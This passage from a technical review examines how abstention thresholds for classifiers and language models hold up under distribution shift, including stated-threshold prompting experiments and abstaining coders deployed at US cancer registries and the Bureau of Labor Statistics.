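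The paper's text describes the same direction as the formula, so this isn't just a misprint. The code may still have used the opposite sign. Kotte reports that updating cut violations from 60% to 4% when the data changed gradually over time, as a working method would. But the printed rule could also reduce violations by raising the threshold until the system stopped answering.

Reversing the sign would not rescue the method in these transfers. If the threshold stays within its limits, the average of $e_t$ over a long period approaches $\alpha$. That average counts abstentions as zeros, so it equals coverage times selective risk, and

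$$\text{selective risk} \approx \frac{\alpha}{\text{coverage}}.$$

If errors are held to 10% of all inputs and the model answers half of them, about 20% of its answers would be wrong. When base error is above the target $\alpha$, the rule can hold the average error per input at $\alpha$ only by abstaining on some inputs, so selective risk must settle above $\alpha$ whatever the step size. The reported failure therefore follows from controlling errors per input and isn't evidence against online updating in general.

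A version that updates only after answered inputs, with the sign reversed, would hold the long-run selective risk itself near $\alpha$. But if a run of errors pushed the threshold above every score, the system would stop answering and receive no more feedback, so the threshold would stay there unless someone labeled some of the inputs on which it abstained. Even with those labels, the rule would control only a long-run average, and the system could give many wrong answers before the threshold adjusted to a sudden shift.

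Kotte also tested a monitor that receives the right answer for every input, including those the system declined. It certified no threshold in any of the 16 transfers, but it did allow the system to answer between 65% and 97% of inputs on streams where the target was achievable. The test by Liu and colleagues on news questions had no such easier cases for comparison. Such a monitor could be practical where the right answers become known later anyway, but otherwise it would mean paying people to label every input, which is the work the system was meant to do.

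SHIFT-JEV includes an alarm that requires no labels. It checks for inputs far from the known data and for changes in how often the model predicts each label, and switches to the stricter threshold when either signal is strong enough. When topic frequencies changed in the news stories, counting predicted labels detected the shift in 95% of streams with the smaller model and 99% with the larger, after about 36 inputs, while methods based on confidence or distance missed it almost every time. Counting also raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of streams without any shift.

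On MMLU, switching reduced the share of streams with a violation from 98% to 44% with the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% with the larger. On CLINC150 with the smaller model, that share rose from 20% to 38%. Coverage there fell from 14% to 5%, or about nine answers in a stream of 200, so a single error puts the risk at 11%. The increase in violations may come mostly from measuring risk on so few answers.

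Saeed and colleagues also set new thresholds with labels from the new domains. In one run, they fine-tuned the models on bank messages, financial tweets and CLINC150 in turn, then certified a separate threshold for each domain on 160 labelled examples. The adapted 4B model was 96% accurate on CLINC150, but with the old thresholds the system still answered none of the requests. With the new CLINC150 threshold, it answered 67% of them and got 3.5% of those answers wrong.

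The other two domains gained little. The system still abstained on every bank message. With the larger model, it answered 7% of the tweets and got 27% of those wrong. Certification also failed on in-domain data for the smaller model, where the new threshold gave a risk of 11.6%. Evidently, 160 examples are too few to rely on, even from the right domain.

### Writing the threshold into the prompt

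A language model used through a text interface may give no confidence score to compare with a threshold. The operator can instead state the threshold in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. Moon tested a rule of this kind proposed by Kalai and colleagues. It tells the model to abstain if its chance of being right is below a given percentage, and it states what an abstention is worth. In half of the tests, the prompt also told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain".

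The table shows average abstention rates for the 12 checkpoints on 500 questions.

| Prompt | No threshold | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 0.75$ | $t = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line about abstaining | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line about abstaining | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Naming the abstention reply had a large effect, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 had almost none. Without the line about abstaining, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold. Other wording changes also had more effect than the threshold. Asking for a short reply at a threshold of 0.75 led to 9% abstention, while setting no threshold and allowing the model to say that it didn't know led to 55%.

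With the abstention line, abstention rates were already so high that they had little room to rise. This does not explain the rates without the line, or the results for eight other open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. With the line, raising the threshold changed these models' abstention rates by between −0.6 and 4.8 points, and several already abstained on between a third and two-thirds of the questions before the threshold was raised.

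Individual decisions were inconsistent too. A model that declines a question at one threshold should also decline it at any higher one, as long as its estimate of the chance that it is right stays the same. Without the abstention line, decisions broke this pattern on 1% to 40% of questions, depending on the checkpoint. This test cannot rule out that stating a threshold changes the model's estimate.

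Moon also showed the models a question, their own answer and the probability that the answer was right, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The models only had to compare the probability with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average response was 0.037. Two larger models did better, Qwen3-14B at 0.46 and Phi-4 at 0.31. When these two had to judge their own answers without a supplied probability, raising the threshold changed their abstention by only about three points.

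At $t = 0.5$, a threshold applied outside the model was clearly better than the prompt with the abstention line, provided that the threshold's calibration labels came from the same mix of questions. With the threshold, the system answered 46% of questions with 71% accuracy. With the prompt, it answered 7% with 82% accuracy and scored 0.067 lower. The threshold's gain probably comes from answering more questions, because Moon found no clear difference in accuracy when both methods answered the same number. At $t = 0.75$ the difference in score was too small to establish, and at $t = 0.9$ both methods scored within 0.01 of what never answering would score. When the calibration labels came from TriviaQA and the questions from PopQA, the threshold scored 0.071 below the prompt at $t = 0.75$.

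These results cover short factual questions and open models that are small by current standards. Moon reports a finding by Kalai and colleagues that four frontier models did abstain more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored lower than if they had never answered. Moon also cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o, a much older model than today's best, abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%. Larger models may therefore respond to a stated threshold without applying it accurately.

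Training on stated thresholds helped OLMo 3 somewhat, but the behaviour did not carry over reliably. After training with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. After training with four thresholds, it did answer more questions at lower thresholds, with coverage of 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But when Moon put the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, coverage at 0.75 rose to 93%.

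## Evidence from systems in practical use

In Moon's tests and the others described so far, researchers had the right answer to every question. An organisation that runs an abstaining system on its own documents has right answers for only some of them, often gets them late, and has to pay people to handle the documents the system declines. Two US systems have public records going back several years. One codes pathology reports for cancer registries supported by the National Cancer Institute (NCI), and the other codes descriptions of workplace injuries for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Both choose codes from fixed lists, so their results may not apply to systems that generate text.

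### Cancer reports from other states and later years

Cancer registrars read free-text pathology reports and assign standard codes for the organ where the cancer began (site), the exact part of that organ (subsite), the type of cell (histology), the side of the body (laterality) and how invasive the tumour is (behaviour). Histology alone has around 600 codes. In *Why I'm not Answering*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2020) built an abstaining classifier to assign these codes. The NCI and the registries wanted at least 95% accuracy on each task and at most 50% abstention. Where the classifier couldn't meet both goals, the team prioritised the abstention limit.

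The classifier has an extra class for abstention, and it abstains when that class gets the highest probability. Let $p_{\text{abs}}$ be the probability of the extra class and $\ell$ the usual training loss on a report, calculated from the other classes alone. Training minimises

$$L = (1-p_{\text{abs}})\,\ell + \lambda \log\frac{1}{1-p_{\text{abs}}}.$$

Abstaining removes part of the usual loss $\ell$ but adds a penalty scaled by $\lambda$. For a given $\ell$, the total is lowest at $p_{\text{abs}} = 1-\lambda/\ell$ if $\ell > \lambda$, and at $p_{\text{abs}} = 0$ otherwise. A fixed $\lambda$ therefore works much like a fixed threshold. The classifier abstains on reports that are hard enough, so it abstains more often if a new source contains more of them.

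The team used about 320,000 reports from Louisiana and Kentucky, tuned $\lambda$ on a held-out part, and then kept it fixed. They tested the classifier on other reports from the same two states and on reports from Utah and New Jersey. The test was retrospective, since registrars had already coded all of these reports.

| Task | Abstention, Louisiana and Kentucky | Selective risk, Louisiana and Kentucky | Abstention, Utah and New Jersey | Selective risk, Utah and New Jersey |
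|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 3.4% |
| Site | 24.5% | 1.2% | 28.9% | 2.0% |
| Laterality | 43.9% | 1.6% | 48.2% | 2.6% |
| Histology | 38.8% | 9.7% | 47.4% | 12.1% |
| Grade (how abnormal the cells look) | 24.1% | 16.7% | 29.7% | 21.8% |
| Subsite | 20.4% | 26.3% | 21.7% | 28.6% |
| Site and behaviour together | 24.5% | 3.4% | 28.9% | 5.4% |
| Site, behaviour and laterality together | 50.8% | 4.4% | 53.6% | 6.1% |

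In the new states, the classifier abstained more on every task except behaviour, where it never abstained, and it still made more errors on the reports it coded. The three tasks with a risk below 5% in the original states stayed below 5% in the new ones, so Dhaubhadel and colleagues' conclusion that the classifier generalises well is fair for single tasks. But a registry needs several codes for each report, and the two combinations in the last rows had a risk below 5% where the team tuned the classifier and above 5% elsewhere, despite the extra abstention.

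Peluso, Danciu and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning uncertainty quantification for clinical text classification*, tested thresholds across time as well as place. They raised the target accuracy to 97%, roughly what registrars achieve, and tried four confidence scores, including MaxProb and the gap between the two highest probabilities. They chose the thresholds on 398,266 reports from five registries and applied them unchanged to 371,820 newer reports from the same registries. Accuracy stayed above 97% on all four tasks with every score. The best scores let the system code 31.1% of reports for histology and 40.3% for subsite.

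This is good evidence that a threshold can hold on real text when the calibration set is very large and the only shift is the passage of a few years. Peluso and colleagues also report accuracy above 97% for California and New Mexico, which supplied no training data, but they call these results more complex to interpret. They compare abstention only for the best score among those that reached the target, and picking that score, like picking an oracle threshold, requires labels from the new registry.

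A classifier with 97% overall accuracy can still perform very differently on individual types of cancer. In *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025) used 1.04 million reports to tune the abstaining classifier to 97% accuracy, which the NCI required by then. For histology, it abstained on 78.5% of the reports. The baseline model, which did not abstain, was right on 78.6%, so a perfect ranking of its predictions by confidence would have let it code up to 81% of reports at 97% accuracy. The abstaining classifier gave all five codes for only 13% of reports.

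The classifier assigned a histology code to 39.8% of the 193,345 reports of ductal carcinoma, the most common breast cancer, and nearly all of those codes were correct. It coded 5.9% of the 9,258 reports of mixed ductal and lobular carcinoma, or about 550, and got all of them wrong. Registrars would code the other 94%, which would limit the effect on cancer statistics, but an operator who tracked only overall accuracy would miss the problem. Jones and colleagues had found a similar pattern on benchmark data, where abstention mostly helped the groups the model already classified well.

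### Automatic coding in live use at the registries

Registries in Georgia, Utah and Louisiana began coding reports automatically between May and August 2021, and 16 registries were doing so by early 2023, according to the National Cancer Institute's *NCI-DOE Tools* (2023). The software assigns codes only if the model's confidence is high enough for the report as a whole and for each of four fields (site, histology, behaviour and laterality). If any field fails, the whole report goes to a registrar, who can use the model's two most likely codes as suggestions. The software also picks 10% for quality control, apparently from the reports that would otherwise get automatic codes.

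Hanson (2024), in *AI in Medicine*, gives the number of registries as 22 and reports that 23% to 27% of pathology reports are coded automatically, with over 98% accuracy on all fields. Elsewhere in the same talk, the share is about 32%. A newer model that reads all the reports on a case together might explain the difference, since the NCI expected it to raise coverage. The accompanying counts, about 230,000 and 270,000 reports, look like projections rather than tallies because they match 27% and 32% of 850,000, which is the number of cancers diagnosed each year in the area covered. The number of reports processed each year is much higher, at more than 3 million according to Peluso and colleagues.

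Hanson does not explain how the team measured the 98%. None of these accounts of the live system gives error rates by registry, year or type of cancer, so the evidence that its thresholds hold in new places still comes from the retrospective tests.

### Workplace injuries and a threshold based on human accuracy

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collects more than 200,000 descriptions of workplace injuries and illnesses a year. If a cleaner slips on a wet gym floor and fractures an arm, the agency assigns codes for the occupation (janitor), the nature of the injury (fracture), the part of the body (arm), the event (a fall) and the source (the floor). Some cases also need a code for a secondary source. Staff assigned all of these codes by hand until 2014.

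Alexander Measure, an economist at the agency, describes how it looked for a threshold. Experts recoded 1,000 cases to establish the right codes. For each possible threshold, the team took the model's code when its confidence was above the threshold and the human code otherwise, then counted how many of the resulting codes were right. They looked for the threshold with the best overall quality. Measure, in *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, also gives the accuracy of each method alone:

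| | Occupation | Nature | Part of body | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 74.3% | 88.2% | 87.4% | 61.7% | 65.8% |
| Human coding | 68.3% | 82.0% | 84.6% | 52.2% | 62.7% |

This procedure has no target risk and sends a case to a person only where people do better than the model. On event codes, people were wrong almost half the time, so coverage can be high even though the model makes many errors. The cancer registries instead compare the model with registrars who are about 97% accurate, which probably explains much of the difference in coverage between the two systems.

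Some of these errors reflect unclear cases rather than bad coding. Measure (2017), in *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding*, reports that pairs of regional experts working independently agreed on only 70.4% of codes. "Firefighter/paramedic", for example, fits two occupation codes equally well. With a sample of 1,000, an accuracy near 74% also has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, so the sample could not separate thresholds whose results differ by less than that.

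The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the share of codes it assigns automatically each year. The table combines these figures, from *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025), with the agency's account of what changed.

| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Part | Source | Secondary source | Event | Change that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | First automatic codes |
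| 2017 | 77% | 70% | 68% | 46% | 0% | 46% | – |
| 2018 | 86% | 94% | 93% | 74% | 0% | 59% | Neural network replaces logistic regression |
| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 91% | 71% | 91% | 73% | Secondary source added |
| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 70% | 50% | 73% | 66% | COVID-19 cases coded by hand |
| 2021 | 81% | 95% | 91% | 94% | 93% | 95% | Transformer model; more types of case collected |
| 2022 | 83% | 95% | 95% | 92% | 94% | 93% | – |
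| 2023 | 89% | 72% | 82% | 84% | 79% | 81% | New system of injury codes |

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in 2020 its staff coded every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona" by hand, rather than relying on the confidence score to recognise the new disease, because such cases were both new and common. Average coverage over the six tasks fell from 85% to 66%. With six codes for each of 200,000 descriptions, that left staff roughly 225,000 more codes to assign. Coverage recovered after the Bureau added these cases to the training data. The agency has not reported what the model would have done with the COVID-19 cases, so the episode does not show whether the threshold would have failed.

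Occupation codes belong to a separate classification from the injury codes replaced in 2023, so they serve as a rough control group. That year, coverage rose by 6 points for occupation but fell by between 8 and 23 points for the five kinds of injury code. The new injury codes are therefore the likely cause of the fall. The figures do not show whether the model became less confident or the agency made its thresholds stricter.

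The published record gives coverage figures for ten years, spanning three types of model and a pandemic, but no yearly error rates for the codes assigned automatically. It therefore cannot show whether accuracy held steady as coverage grew.

### When the model or the code list changes

A new model can give the same answer a different confidence score. Peluso and colleagues tested a sigmoid output layer as well as softmax. The sigmoid layer scores each code independently, so its probabilities need not sum to one, and a threshold of 0.9 does not mean the same thing for both layers. Another of their scores, MaxProb divided by the entropy of the probabilities, can exceed 1.

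When the US Bureau of Labor Statistics switched to a neural network in 2018, coverage for the nature of the injury rose from 70% to 94%. A better model, a new threshold or a shift in the scale of the confidence scores could each have contributed. It is unclear from the public accounts how much each did, or whether the agency chose new thresholds each time it changed models. Even coverage was hard to predict exactly. For occupation in 2018, Alex Measure estimated 91%, and the actual figure was 86%.

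Resetting a threshold takes little computing if the threshold is separate from the model and the operator has suitable labels. The abstaining classifier takes more computing to adjust because it must be retrained for each new target accuracy, which is one reason Peluso and colleagues recommend separate thresholds. At 98% accuracy on the newer reports, their best score also let the system code the subsite for slightly more reports than the abstaining classifier did (138,949 compared with 134,152), and its answers covered more of the 312 subsite codes (132 compared with 108).

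New sites and categories are harder to deal with than a change of scale. De Angeli, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Class Imbalance in Out-of-Distribution Datasets*, found that classifiers without abstention lose accuracy on reports from unseen registries, and traced part of the loss to differences in how common each cancer is. Laboratories also write their reports differently, and the conventions change over time. Histology codes are merged, split or added as medical knowledge changes, and a model trained on the old list cannot give a new code until someone has labelled examples of it.

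### Labels that arrive late or only for some reports

Hanson puts the lag in US cancer reporting at two years. With labels that late, a threshold updated online would respond to a shift long after it began. Only registries that have an agreement with Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which helps develop the models, contribute new training data, and they send it twice a year. Other registries depend on labelled data from elsewhere, even if their own reports look different. Peluso and colleagues accept this limit and recommend choosing thresholds on existing labelled data, since a new registry may have none of its own.

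The labels can also be wrong for individual reports, because a registrar assigns codes to a tumour after consulting all its records, and every report on that tumour gets the same codes. One breast report describes only ductal carcinoma but is labelled mixed ductal and lobular, perhaps because of evidence in another document. The classifier's answer of "ductal" counts as an error although it fits the text. Measured selective risk can therefore be too high, and some of the abstention needed to reach 97% may be due to labels that can't be predicted from the report alone.

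In routine use, most new labels come from reports on which the system abstains, because registrars code those by hand. These labels do not directly measure the error rate of the automatic codes. The model may also influence them if registrars see its two best guesses first. Peluso and colleagues warn that wrong suggestions can bias human coders. The BLS avoided this bias in its expert sample by hiding the original codes and sending each case to three experts in different regions.

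A registry can estimate the error rate of its automatic codes by checking a random sample of them. If it codes 10,000 reports automatically in a year, the 10% quality-control rule provides 1,000 checks. If these reveal 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is 1.2% to 3.1%, which is precise enough for a yearly review of the whole registry. For a rare cancer with only 50 checked reports, an error rate of up to about 6% would still be plausible even if the checks found no errors. The BLS likewise plans to hold back a sample of cases and reassess them continually. Neither organisation's accounts give the results of these checks or what they cost.

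The BLS has also limited its risk by expanding its use of automated coding slowly. *OSS in the Federal Statistical System* (Oh, 2024) notes that the agency first used the model only to review codes assigned by people. It then automated about a quarter of the occupation codes and added other tasks over five years. None of these accounts describes an automatic drift alarm, and in the one sudden shift on record, staff wrote a keyword rule instead.

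### How much work reviewers can take

Abstention creates manual work for registrars. For histology, moving the 2020 classifier from Louisiana and Kentucky to Utah and New Jersey would have left them with 22% more reports to code, and the risk on the reports it still classified rose anyway. Restoring the old risk would have required even more manual coding. Registries may have few people to spare, since *Development and Application of Deep Learning Models for Case Finding* describes rising workloads at pathology laboratories and staff shortages at cancer registries. The NCI's 50% limit on abstention works like the minimum-coverage requirements in certification, but without a proof.

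In content moderation, the number of available reviewers often limits how many comments people can check. If moderators can review 10% of comments and the model's confidence normally falls below the abstention threshold on 10%, the system works as intended. If a news event raises that share to 25%, the system has to decide the remaining low-confidence cases, 15% of all comments, without human review. The reviewers' workload stays fixed, but the error rate can rise.

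*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compares ways of choosing which comments to review when capacity is limited. Sending moderators the comments the model was least certain about consistently worked better than the common practice of sending those with the highest toxicity scores. This makes sense because moderators have little to correct when a comment is almost certainly toxic. The comparison used benchmark data, so it does not show how error rates or queues would change on a real platform.

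Abstention may delay the items that people most need to see quickly. *Large-scale deep learning for metastasis detection in pathology reports* presents a model that reads reports for signs that a cancer has spread, developed on 60,471 reports from four registries. Hanson evaluated the model on past reports before it went into production, and gives results for a threshold of 0.955. Among the reports the model classified, recall (the share of true cases found) was 96.9%, compared with 89.4% without abstention.

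But the model abstained on 48% of reports that showed a metastasis and on only 18% of those that did not. Reviewers would therefore receive about 7,200 of the 14,959 reports with a metastasis, and the higher recall figure excludes them. The overall abstention rate varied between 23% and 32% in repeated tests, so an office that planned for the 27% average could have 18% more reports to review than expected.
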